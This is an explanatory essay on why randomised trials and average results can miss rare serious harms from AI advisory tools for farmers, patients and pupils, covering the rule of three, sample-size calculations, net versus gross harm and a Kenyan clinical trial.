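# Detecting rare serious harms when AI advisory tools are rolled out to millions

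## AI advice at scale and the harms that average results can hide

An AI advisory tool gives people advice that they then act on. Most current tools run on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. Farmers use them to decide what to spray and when to sow, patients to work out whether a symptom needs a doctor, and pupils to get help with schoolwork. Some of the tools have passed a million users. The studies behind such rollouts mostly compare averages among a few hundred to a few thousand people, which can show whether a tool helps the typical user but is much less likely to detect a failure that seriously harms one user in ten thousand.

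### How people get the advice, and how many do

Farmers can describe a sick crop to an app by voice or text, or send a photograph, and get back a diagnosis and something to try. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) gives the example of a Kenyan maize grower who speaks to an app in Kikuyu and photographs her crop's leaves. The app confirms fall armyworm, a pest whose larvae devastate maize, and recommends a chemical spray that she cannot afford.

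FarmerChat, an AI farming advice app from the non-profit Digital Green, has grown quickly. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) reports over 1 million users in February 2026, and Digital Green put the figure at more than 1.6 million farmers in June. The OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) reports more than 2.1 million by September. Digital Green reports that 70% of active users apply advice within 30 days, and Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users* cites two outside evaluations in India that found 60% and 67%.

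Most people don't need a special app to get health advice, because they can type their symptoms into a general chatbot and then decide what to do next. OpenAI reported in July, in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), that more than 300 million people a week bring health-related questions to ChatGPT. An earlier OpenAI figure, cited in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), was more than 40 million people a day. Both totals include harmless uses such as decoding a medical bill. A June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults gives a better idea of how many people use chatbots in riskier ways. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 34% use chatbots for some health purpose, 25% to figure out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor, which is a form of triage (sorting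 patients by how urgently they need care).

It is less clear how many people then follow the advice. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) found only 63 chatbot users in their sample of online survey workers. Of these, 30 had followed the advice and 12 had checked it against another source.

The tutoring app in Estonia's national programme, AI Leap, often answers a pupil's request with a question. When a pupil asks for an essay on the Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the pupil is short of time, as Apolitical's *AI Leap* describes. The programme's pilot year covered all 154 of the country's upper secondary schools and roughly 20,000 students. By March 2026, 7,700 of them had activated accounts, and just under half of those used the app each week. In May the education minister said that about half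 of the 20,000 were using it, as Fintech Baltic (2026) reported. Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025) describes a plan to add another 38,000 students during 2026, and a November 2026 notice on the same site reports that the programme is expanding across general and vocational schools.

Elsewhere, announced rollouts are much larger than actual use so far. xAI (2025), the company behind the chatbot Grok, promised to reach over one million students in more than 5,000 Salvadoran schools within two years. Nine months later, El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) described an initial pilot with 1,198 students in 171 schools. In Lima, a maths tutor and career coach had reached about 4,500 students in 85 public schools, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence in Action in Latin America's Schools* (2026). The UK government is still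 choosing suppliers for England. It expects up to eight successful bids, with tools available to schools from 2027, according to its *EdTech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*.

### Serious harm, and why the mean hardly registers it

Serious harm here means death, hospital admission, lasting injury, abuse or self-harm, or the loss of a livelihood such as a season's crop. A hazard is an answer that could lead to harm, whether or not anyone comes to harm. The two often don't occur together, because the outcome also depends on what the person does with the answer. If the spray in Pethe's example had been the wrong one, the farmer would have avoided the damage because she couldn't afford to buy it. A reviewer checking the app's answers would still count a hazard, even though a visit to her field would show no harm from the advice.

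The background rate is how often the same bad outcome happens to people who do not use the tool. It is high for farmers. The OpenAI Foundation cites a study of six African countries in which adverse climate events hit about a third of sampled plots in a typical year. Many crops fail for lack of rain, so a farmer whose crop failed because of bad advice may not know that the advice was the cause. The background rate also depends on the advice people would get without the tool. Government advisers reach only 10% of farm households in India, Pethe notes, and the dealers who fill some of the gap earn money from what they recommend. A fair count of the harm a tool does is the excess over this background rate. The excess can be negative even when the tool causes some farmers to lose their crops, because it may prevent many more losses than it causes.

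The average effect, the main result in most evaluations, is the difference in mean outcome between people offered the tool and people not offered it. A made-up example shows how little rare, serious harms can change it.

Suppose a million farmers each earn $1,000 a year, and a chatbot raises the income of nearly all of them by 5%, or $50. A hundred of them follow a wrong answer and lose the whole year's income. The mean gain is then about $49.90 (4.99%) instead of $50 (5%). No survey of farm incomes could detect a ten-cent difference, because those incomes vary with rainfall and market prices. Even if a thousand farmers lost their year's income, the mean gain would be $48.95, and an evaluator would be right to report that the tool works.

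A funder might well still go ahead with the chatbot, perhaps setting aside some money for compensation, because the farmers as a group gain about $50 million and the unlucky hundred lose $100,000 between them. But the funder has to know about those hundred farmers first, and many smallholders have little or nothing to fall back on if a harvest fails.

In health and education the problem can be worse, because the outcome a study averages may not capture the serious harm. A trial of a tutor usually measures test scores. If a pupil in distress confides in the tutor, gets a bad reply and hurts herself, the trial may record only a missing test score. Satisfaction ratings have the same weakness. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 95% of Americans who use chatbots for health rate the information at least somewhat helpful. The other 5% found it of little use, but that doesn't show whether it harmed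 them, and a survey can't include anyone who died after false reassurance.

Even a low rate of harm can affect many people when a tool is widely used. A rate of one in 10,000, chosen only for illustration, would mean 210 of FarmerChat's 2.1 million users, 30,000 of the people who ask ChatGPT about their health in a single week, and two of the 20,000 Estonian students. With only two cases, Estonia could run the programme for a year and attribute both to bad luck.

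### What a randomised trial compares

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose who gets the tool. Because chance formed the two groups, they should resemble each other in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If their outcomes later differ by more than chance would explain, the tool is the likely cause. Without random assignment, that inference is shaky. Farmers who download an advice app may be younger or richer than their neighbours, and might have had better harvests anyway. El Salvador's pilot has a related difficulty because the wider programme also brings teacher training, new materials and better connectivity. The government describes the results as promising, but President Bukele has said that the AI tutors should not get all the credit, as El Salvador in English reports.

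Researchers often run cluster-randomised trials, which randomly assign whole groups (villages, classrooms, all of one clinician's patients) instead of individuals. They do this mainly because advice spreads. A farmer who learns from an app that a pest is coming will tell the farmer next door, and a doctor who has picked up a habit from an AI assistant cannot drop it for every second patient. If the neighbour or patient is in the comparison group, that group has received part of the treatment, and the measured difference shrinks. Sometimes the reason is practical, since a school would rather give a tutor to a whole class than to every second child.

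People in one village share soil, weather and a market, so fifty farmers from one village provide less information than fifty farmers from fifty villages. Grouping farmers by village can also make rare harms harder to detect. A wrong answer about a local pest could hurt a dozen farmers in one valley in the same week, and a trial with no villages in that valley would miss the harm.

Some people who get the tool ignore it. Most trials use intention-to-treat analysis, which compares people by the group the lottery put them in, whether or not they used the tool. People who choose to use a tool differ from those who don't, so dropping the non-users would bring back the bias that the lottery removed. Intention-to-treat analysis also estimates the effect of offering the tool to everyone, which is what a ministry wants to know.

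Averaging results over everyone given access, however, makes a rare harm harder to detect when many of them don't use the tool. In March 2026, fewer than one in five students in Estonia's programme used the app in a given week. In a trial with that level of use, a harm that affects one in ten thousand regular users would affect only about one in fifty thousand of all the students given access.

The University of Tartu is running a large randomised trial of the Estonian app with Stanford University and OpenAI. According to Apolitical, the trial combines students' chat logs with standardised tests and tracks motivation, persistence, learning strategies and self-regulation. These are good measures of whether the app helps students learn, but they don't cover serious harm. The university's Centre for Ethics has separately analysed the programme's risks, and AI Leap, which published an overview,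 notes that the scenarios will not necessarily come true. The scenarios are useful for deciding what to watch for, but they don't show how often harm occurs.

### How AI advice differs from a drug or a human adviser

An AI tool can be compared to a new drug or to an inexpensive human adviser, but both comparisons are incomplete. The drug comparison is appealing because medicine has long experience with rare harms from products that millions of people use. People who compare the tool to a human adviser may ask only whether it makes fewer mistakes.

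The first difference from a human adviser is that a single mistake can reach many more people. Most countries have one agricultural adviser for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers, according to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*. An adviser who is wrong about a herbicide can do damage in one district, but the adviser in the next district may well make different mistakes. FarmerChat's users all depend on the same few models. Digital Green describes the output of its fine-tuned models (models it has trained further for the task) as "high-quality, consistent responses", but when an answer is wrong, that consistency means many people with the same problem are likely to get much the same wrong answer. If someone notices the mistake, one correction can also reach all of them, which is an advantage over retraining thousands of advisers. Rural Voice reports that agronomists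 and veterinarians regularly check FarmerChat's answers and feed corrections back.

Drugs can also reach millions of people, but every patient takes the same compound, while a chatbot's advice varies with what the user types. The physician Ranji, in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, stresses that the accuracy of a model's advice depends heavily on the information it gets, whereas clinicians train for years to draw the relevant details out of a muddled account. A dangerous failure may therefore occur only with one combination of symptom and phrasing, or only for one crop in one language. A study will miss that failure if none of its participants ask the question that triggers it.

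AI tools can also change suddenly, because a provider can replace the model behind a chatbot for everyone at once. By contrast, a tablet sold today contains the same active ingredient as the one in the trial that got it approved, and human advisers change their habits slowly and one at a time. In its July 2026 announcement, OpenAI credited one new model, GPT-5.5 Instant, with better health answers for all free users, and offered paying users a stronger one, GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer models did better on the company's health tests, so the change was probably good on average, but an update that improves most answers can also make a few wrong that used to be right. A trial takes months or years, and by the time its results appear, they may describe a model that hardly anyone still uses.

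The most important difference for finding harm is that the provider of an AI adviser usually never learns what happened to the user. A village adviser sees the field again next season. A family doctor often hears when a patient ends up in hospital, and in many countries drug companies must collect reports of suspected side effects for as long as they sell the drug. When a chatbot conversation ends, the log looks the same whether the user recovered, died or lost interest. OpenAI describes safety work in which it developed scenarios and scoring guides with hundreds of physicians, and physicians tested the system before release. This is a serious effort to find hazards, but it doesn't include following up with the people who asked for advice.

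Monitoring of farm tools goes slightly further, since surveys establish whether farmers acted on the advice, but not whether the crop survived. The OpenAI Foundation suggests that farmers could use chatbots to report what happened on their land. This would help, but farmers who lost a crop by following an app's advice may not want to use it again, so their losses could go unreported.

If a trial gives a tool to 2,000 people and finds a clear average benefit and no serious harm, it has all but ruled out a serious harm rate of one in a hundred. But a tool that seriously harms one user in ten thousand would most likely have produced the same result. Finding no serious harm is therefore too easy a test, and a favourable study should be judged by how high a rate of serious harm it could have missed.

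## How many users it takes to see a rare harm

### What a clean record rules out

When a study finds no serious harm at all, one line of algebra gives the highest rate it could have missed. Suppose every user has the same chance p of coming to serious harm. One user escapes harm with probability 1 − p, and n independent users all escape it with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians treat a rate as still plausible if it would produce a clean record at least 5% of the time, so the highest plausible rate solves

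(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. If no event occurs in n independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. A ministry that wants 99% confidence can replace 0.05 with 0.01, which changes the 3 to about 4.6.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to apply the rule whenever a colleague reported a complication rate of zero. Their examples were published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true rate could still have been 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100.

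The table below applies the rule to four sizes of study. The third column turns the rate into people, using FarmerChat's 2.1 million farmers.

| Users followed, none harmed | Highest plausible rate | Harmed users at that rate, out of 2.1 million | Chance of seeing at least one case if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% (exactly 2.95%) | 63,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 6,300 | 10% |
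| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 630 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 333,333 | 6 | almost 100% |

A study of 1,000 users would miss a harm that affects one in 10,000 about nine times out of ten. Vaccine makers ran into this limit with a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children. A serious side effect came to light only after the vaccine had gone on sale, and the vaccine left the market permanently. *Adverse events and vaccination* (Jacobson, 2001) argues that such late discoveries are mathematically predictable. Ten thousand subjects may give an excellent estimate of how well a vaccine works, but they are too few to rule out a rare harm, which shows up only after hundreds of thousands of doses.

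The n in the formula is also easy to overstate. When a study reports no serious adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. If 10,000 farmers get an app and a follow-up survey reaches 4,000 of them, n is 4,000. If the survey's questions would pick up only half of the lost crops, the study is equivalent to one that detects every loss among about 2,000 farmers. The highest plausible rate is then 1 in 667, instead of the 1 in 3,333 calculated from all 10,000. Counting conversations instead of users overstates n even more. A million conversations in a year without a reported harm come from only 10,000 people if each user has a hundred.

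Some statisticians think the rule is too pessimistic. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that cautious upper bounds can lead to bad decisions. They prefer to express prior knowledge as a probability distribution, update it with the data, and use the whole result. Suppose two chatbots have harmed nobody, one in a trial of 1,000 people and the other in a trial of 10,000. A ministry that picks the chatbot with the smaller upper bound will pick the one tested on more people, which may not be the safer one. Pessimism also compounds when analysts multiply upper bounds, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. If a bad answer and a farmer's decision to act on it each have an upper bound of 1%, the product is 1 in 10,000, but the true rates are unlikely to both be at their upper bounds.

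This is a good objection to using the rule to rank tools, but it helps less with a single new tool. We can express prior knowledge as a number m of harm-free users we treat as already observed. After a trial of n users with no harm, the bound is about 3/(m + n). For a trial of 1,000 users to give a bound of 1 in 10,000, m has to be 29,000, so nearly all of the reassurance comes from what people believed before the trial. They may have good reasons for those beliefs, such as long experience with a similar tool under close watch, but the developer is often the most confident.

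### Seeing a case and showing that the tool raised the rate

The rule of three can also help planners choose how many users to study. If a harm affects a fraction p of users, a study needs about 3/p users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. For a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 users, that is about 30,000. A 95% chance of seeing at least three cases, enough to start looking like a pattern, requires about 63,000.

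A single case can show that an AI tool caused a harm if nothing else could have caused it. If a chatbot invents a pesticide mixture that no label, dealer or neighbour has ever recommended, and the mixture poisons a farmer, evaluators don't need a comparison group. But most serious harms also happen without AI, so evaluators have to show that they happen more often with the tool than without it.

That takes two groups, and many more people. With p1 for the rate in the comparison group and p2 for the rate in the group with the tool, the usual approximation is

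n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the tool makes no difference. The 0.84 sets statistical power at 80%, where power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The square bracket measures how much the two rates vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference that the evaluator hopes to detect. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample size calculations, gives a slightly longer formula that produces almost the same answer here.

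Suppose a tool doubles the rate of a harm from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The first term is 7.84, the bracket is 0.00029995 and the squared difference is 0.00000001, which gives about 235,000 people per group, or 470,000 in total. In a trial of that size, the evaluator would expect about 24 cases without the tool and 47 with it. With a tenth of the people, the expected counts would be about two and five, a difference that often occurs by chance.

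Detecting a benefit takes far fewer people. Education researchers often express gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary between pupils, and they regard a gain of 0.2 standard deviations as small. To detect a gain of that size, a trial needs about 393 pupils per group, according to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*. A trial with twice that many pupils could have excellent power for its main result and still have almost no chance of detecting a doubling of self-harm from a rate of 1 in 10,000.

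The number also depends heavily on the background rate. In the next table, the tool always causes one extra case per 10,000 users, and only the background rate changes.

| Background rate | Rate with the tool | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 10 in 10,000 | 11 in 10,000 | 1.6 million |
| 100 in 10,000 | 101 in 10,000 | 15.6 million |
| 1,000 in 10,000 | 1,001 in 10,000 | 141 million |

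Beasley notes that almost every adverse event has some background incidence, so proving a difference takes a larger sample. But Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, observe that a higher background rate can increase a study's power. Both can be right, because the effect of the background rate depends on how the drug changes the risk. If it doubles whatever risk a patient already has, a common event is easier to study, and detecting a doubling from 1 in 100 takes only about 2,300 people per group. If it instead adds a fixed number of cases, a high background rate makes them harder to detect. Bad farming advice probably adds a fixed number of cases, since a wrong herbicide dose ruins a field regardless of how many neighbouring fields fail for lack of rain. One farmer in ten may lose a season's crop anyway, so no practical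 randomised trial could detect an excess of one in 10,000 by counting failed crops. The evaluator has to count something narrower, such as cases of herbicide damage, which have a much lower background rate.

*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* shows how drug researchers handled the same difficulty with an emergency painkiller. If none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the rule of three would put the highest plausible rate at 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected 16 patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they added a comparison group of similar size and a second one of 10,000 patients.

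When a harm's background rate is very low, a trial with no cases may still not rule out a large increase. Hammad and colleagues describe a drug tested in 6,000 patients for six months each, or 3,000 patient-years. With no liver failure among them, the rate could be as high as 1 per 1,000 patient-years. If the background rate is 1 per 100,000, the trial has ruled out only increases of more than a hundredfold.

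Some researchers enrol far more patients than they need to see one case. A safety study of motherwort injection, which doctors use to stop bleeding, needed about 3,800 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one adverse reaction, given an earlier estimate of 0.079%. The researchers chose to enrol 20,000, partly to estimate the rate precisely and find out who was at risk, according to *Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation*. At the earlier rate, they can expect about 16 reactions.

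### Why real studies need more people still

The figure of 235,000 depends on three assumptions: researchers assign people individually, everyone in the tool group uses the tool, and harms to different people are independent. None of these assumptions holds for AI advisory tools.

When researchers assign whole villages or clinics, they have to multiply the sample by the design effect, which corrects for the similarity of people in the same group. For groups of equal size m it is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ (the intra-cluster correlation) runs from 0, if people in a group are no more alike than people in different groups, to 1, if everyone in a group has the same outcome. With 50 farmers per village and a ρ of only 0.01, the design effect is 1.49, so a trial that needed 235,000 farmers in each arm now needs 350,000. The design effect is much larger for large groups. The CHICO trial, which tried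 to reduce unnecessary antibiotics for children with coughs, assigned whole doctors' practices with about 750 registered children each. *Multi-faceted intervention to improve management of antibiotics for children* reports an assumed ρ of 0.03. By this formula, the 750 children in one practice provide about as much information as 32 unrelated children, and even 10,000 children in one practice would provide only as much as about 33. Researchers therefore have to recruit more practices, which costs much more than adding children. Rare outcomes often have a smaller ρ, but a trial team seldom knows it in advance.

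Low use is usually a bigger problem. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps non-users in the tool group, so if only a share u of that group uses the tool, the difference between the groups shrinks to u times its full size. The sample needed to detect it grows by roughly 1/u². If one in five people use the tool, roughly the level in Estonia's programme, the sample rises 25-fold, from 235,000 to 5.9 million per group. The full formula gives 4.3 million, because fewer extra cases also mean less random variation. The number of users needed just to see a case grows only by 1/u, from 30,000 to 150,000.

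People in the comparison group may also use AI, which shrinks the difference further. Suppose that 60% of the tool group used a health chatbot and 34% of the comparison group did, the same share as among American adults in the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues. With a gap in use of only 26 percentage points, the sample would have to be about 15 times as large as if everyone in the tool group and no one in the comparison group used one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends tracking actual use in both groups and estimating, as a secondary analysis, the effect on people who used the tool because they were assigned to it. This estimate better reflects the risk to real users, but it does not increase the trial's power, because the calculation enlarges the estimate and its margin of error by the same factor.

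A harm may also fall entirely on a small group. Suppose 1% of users ask about a particular disease in a particular language, and the tool seriously harms 1 in 100 of them and no one else. The overall rate is 1 in 10,000, so a general trial needs the same enormous sample as before. But an evaluator who suspected in advance that this group was at risk could recruit only from it. About 300 people would give a 95% chance of seeing a case, and a comparison with a background rate of 1 in 10,000 would take roughly 800 per trial arm. This is probably the largest reduction in sample size available to anyone designing a trial for rare harm, but identifying the group in advance is hard.

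Searching through subgroups after a trial is a poor way to find rare harms. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, warn that finding out whom a tool helps or hurts takes far more data than measuring its average effect, and that testing many subgroups easily produces false positives. They ask researchers to register their subgroup analyses before the trial starts. Even a registered analysis will miss the harm if the trial excludes the people at risk, such as children, pregnant women or speakers of minority languages, however many others take part.

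Errors that many users share cause a different problem. The rule of three multiplies together each user's chance of avoiding harm, which is valid only if users are harmed independently. Suppose a pest appears in one village in 500, an app gives every farmer there the same wrong advice, and one farmer in 20 follows it and loses the crop. The overall rate is again 1 in 10,000. A trial of 10,000 independent farmers would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one such loss. If the 10,000 come from 200 villages of 50, the chance falls to about 31%, because in most such trials the pest appears in none of the villages. A 95% chance would take about 81,000 farmers in 1,600 villages, compared with 30,000 independent farmers.

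A trial's length similarly limits what it can detect. A trial with ten thousand farmers in one rainy season provides no evidence about what the app recommends in a drought, and adding more farmers does not help.

When shared errors eventually cause harm, they tend to affect several people in the same place within weeks. A local official is more likely to notice such a cluster than the same number of losses scattered across a country.

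### Harms caused and harms averted

Even a trial with millions of participants would show only the net change in deaths, not how many deaths the chatbot caused. Suppose that among a million people without a chatbot, 1,000 would die in a year because they sought medical care too late. A chatbot saves 200 of them by persuading them to go in time, but 150 others die because it falsely reassures them and they delay care they would otherwise have sought in time. The trial would show 950 deaths instead of 1,000.

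Gross harm is the number of people the tool harmed who would otherwise have been fine, here 150. Net harm is gross harm minus the number of people the tool saved from harm, here 150 − 200 = −50. A trial compares totals, so it can estimate only net harm. If the chatbot had saved 150 people instead of 200, a perfect trial would have found no difference, even though 150 people had died because of the advice.

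The totals set only very wide limits on gross harm. With 950 deaths per million in the chatbot group and 1,000 in the other, the chatbot may have killed nobody and saved 50 people per million. It could also have caused all 950 deaths and prevented 1,000 others. Randomisation cannot narrow this range, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the chatbot. To find the 150, somebody has to examine individual cases and ask what the chatbot advised and what the patient would otherwise have done.

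One position is that only net harm should decide a rollout, because deaths caused by a ministry withholding a useful tool count as much as deaths caused by a bad answer, and there may be more of them. The National Academies' *Priorities for the National Vaccine Plan* (2010) applies this reasoning to vaccines. Even trials with 100,000 participants may miss a harm that affects one person in a million, and delaying a vaccine that works to collect more safety data means more cases and deaths from a preventable disease.

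A ministry can usually ask for a better tool, though, rather than just accept or reject the current one. The oral polio vaccine prevented far more paralysis than it caused, so on net harm alone there was no case against it. But it occasionally paralysed someone, doctors counted those cases, and the United States eventually switched to an inactivated vaccine that could not cause the disease. A net figure would never have prompted the change. In the chatbot example, an update that corrected the false reassurance could save another 150 people while still saving the original 200.

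Others hold that harm to the people a tool hurts should be counted separately, even if the tool does more good than harm overall. Those people may not be the ones who benefit, perhaps because they speak a language that the model handles badly, and saving someone else does not compensate them. The provider is also responsible for a death its own advice caused in a way that it is not responsible for every death better advice might have prevented. But existing advice, including advice from dealers with something to sell, also causes harm, and hardly anyone counts it. A regulator who counted only the crops lost through an app would reject apps that left farmers better off overall. Alarm about individual cases can also do great damage. When publicity about suspected injuries from the whooping cough vaccine frightened parents in Britain and Japan, vaccination fell sharply and epidemics returned.

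Net harm seems the right basis for deciding whether to offer a tool, provided someone works it out separately for groups the ministry can identify and treat differently. If speakers of one language lose on balance while everyone else gains, the ministry can withhold the tool in that language. Gross harm is the better guide to what needs fixing and who deserves compensation, so a trial that shows a net benefit is not a reason to stop collecting data on gross harm.

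### What "no significant difference" leaves open

Researchers often report that serious harms did not differ significantly between the groups in a trial. Readers and some researchers tend to take this as evidence of safety. The James Lind Library's *Recognition of the need for adequate numbers of observations in clinical trials* recounts how Freiman and her colleagues showed in 1978 that many authors treated a failure to find a significant difference as proof that none existed.

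If an AI tool doubles the rate of a serious harm from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a trial with 5,000 people per group has only about a 25% chance of finding a significant difference. A typical result would be five cases without the tool and ten with it. That difference is not statistically significant, although the data are compatible with anything from about a third fewer cases with the tool to nearly six times as many. Smaller trials are more likely to produce this apparently reassuring result. A trial of an AI assistant in Kenyan clinics also had a problem with statistical power.

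To support a claim of safety, the researchers have to set a non-inferiority margin, the largest excess of harm they would accept, before the trial. They may call the tool acceptably safe only if the whole confidence interval for the excess lies below that margin. A small trial fails this test because its interval is too wide.

If the tool makes no difference, each group needs about 7.84 × 2p(1 − p)/d² people, where p is the background rate and d is the margin. When both are 1 in 10,000, that is about 157,000 people. Halving the margin to 1 in 20,000 raises the number to about 627,000.

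The CHICO trial used such a margin. Cutting back on antibiotics might leave a few children with untreated infections, so the researchers had to check that hospital admissions did not rise too much. They expected one admission per 100 children and set the margin at one more per 100. To test this and a second main outcome, a 10% cut in antibiotics dispensed, the trial needed 155 practices per group, or about 116,000 children. Even in a trial this large, the margin would allow 10,000 extra admissions per million children, so an AI health tool with a million young users would need a much stricter one.

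Choosing the margin therefore means deciding how many people may come to harm, and whoever chooses it should state it as a number of people. For FarmerChat's 2.1 million farmers, a margin of 1 in 10,000 would mean accepting up to 210 extra lost livelihoods. Those choosing the margin will be tempted to pick whatever margin they can test with the trial their budget allows.

Low use can hide harm in a non-inferiority trial, because people who ignore the tool make the two groups look alike. This favours the tool's promoters, whereas in an ordinary trial low use works against them by making a benefit harder to prove. If one in five people in the group offered an app uses it, and it seriously harms 1 in 2,000 of its users, the excess across the whole group is 1 in 10,000, and the app may look five times safer than it is. Researchers who test for safety should therefore set the non-inferiority margin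 for actual users and report the estimated effect on them alongside the intention-to-treat result.

### Which mistake to guard against

Studies are usually designed with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real effect, so they guard more against false alarms. This makes sense when testing a claimed benefit, because missing one often just means running another study. For serious harm, missing a real effect seems the worse mistake.

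Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue for reversing the priorities. They focus on the danger that AI might help malicious people cause harm, but much of their statistical argument also applies here. They want researchers to plan for the smallest effect that would worry them, aim for at least 95% power, and correct only lightly for testing many outcomes at once, because strict corrections can hide real risks. When a result is not significant, researchers should test whether the effect lies within limits fixed in advance. Drug safety researchers already follow part of this advice. Hammad and colleagues note that most trials do not correct for the number of harms examined, partly because many regulators prefer to err on the side of caution.

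By contrast, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims about the impact of AI, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. Higher power and a stricter threshold both require larger trials. To detect the doubling from 1 in 10,000, a trial needs about 390,000 people per group with 95% power at the 0.05 threshold, about 400,000 with ordinary power at the stricter threshold, and nearly 600,000 with both 95% power and the stricter threshold.

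The two sets of advice conflict less than they appear to from the numbers, because a trial need not hold every claim to the same standard. The stricter threshold suits a headline claim that a tutor raises test scores. For harm, under the same guidelines, researchers should name the possible harms beforehand, collect data on them in both groups and report them all, including those that are not statistically significant. A trial team can follow both sets of advice by requiring strong evidence before claiming a benefit and taking weaker evidence of harm seriously.

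With the original 235,000 per group, an evaluator could reach 95% power by accepting much weaker evidence, but about one in eight harmless tools would then set off a false alarm for that outcome. Testing many outcomes also makes false alarms more likely. A team that tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, in either direction, even if the tool has no effect.

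How much this matters depends on what an alarm leads to. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, accept looser error rates in early drug studies because a mistaken result there leads only to another trial, whereas one in a late trial could expose many patients to a useless treatment. An alarm about an AI tool could likewise lead only to a review of the relevant conversations, which takes little work. If every alarm led to the tool being withdrawn, a loose threshold would soon deprive people of useful advice.

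Hardly anyone will pay for a randomised trial with half a million participants to look for one rare harm, but a popular tool gets that many users anyway. FarmerChat added about 1.1 million farmers between February and September 2026, more than twice the total in the 470,000-person trial. The provider still lacks a comparison group and a record of what happened to the farmers. Releasing a tool in waves can provide the comparison group. Analysts who check the results every month need sequential tests, which allow for repeated looks at the data.

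## Randomised trials of AI in health care

In April 2025, researchers in Kenya began one of the first randomised trials to test whether a large language model improves patients' health, not just clinicians' decisions. They enrolled 9,691 patients, about a fiftieth of the 470,000 needed to detect a rise in a harm from 1 in 10,000 patients to 2 in 10,000. But they followed up nearly all their patients and had independent doctors review every serious event, so the trial is a good test of how much a careful study of realistic size can establish about rare harm.

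### A second opinion in 16 Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see patients on their own. Its AI tool, AI Consult, is part of the electronic medical record. While the officer types, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the notes in the background and shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. The officer can read the advice and is free to ignore it. Patients never see it, and the model costs about four cents per patient.

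Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert from the AI tool prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would have sent him home without the alert. She noticed this success because the alert interrupted her, but if the tool had wrongly shown a green light, the boy would have gone home and she might never have learned of the defect.

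In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it. Patients belonged to the group of the officer who saw them. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient came back with the problem unresolved, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death.

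Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). For rare events, an odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two rates, so 0.77 means about 23% fewer failures with the tool. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, or about 8% more failures.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

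The two results can point in opposite directions if the groups had different mixes of patients. Suppose that without the tool, treatment fails for 1% of patients at one clinic and 4% at another, and that the tool cuts both rates by a fifth. The comparison group has 3,000 patients from the first clinic and 1,000 from the second, so treatment fails for 70 of the 4,000 (1.75%). The tool group has 2,000 from each clinic, so treatment fails for 16 patients from the first and 64 from the second, or 80 of the 4,000 (2%). The tool helped at both clinics, but its group had more failures because more of its patients came from the clinic with the higher failure rate.

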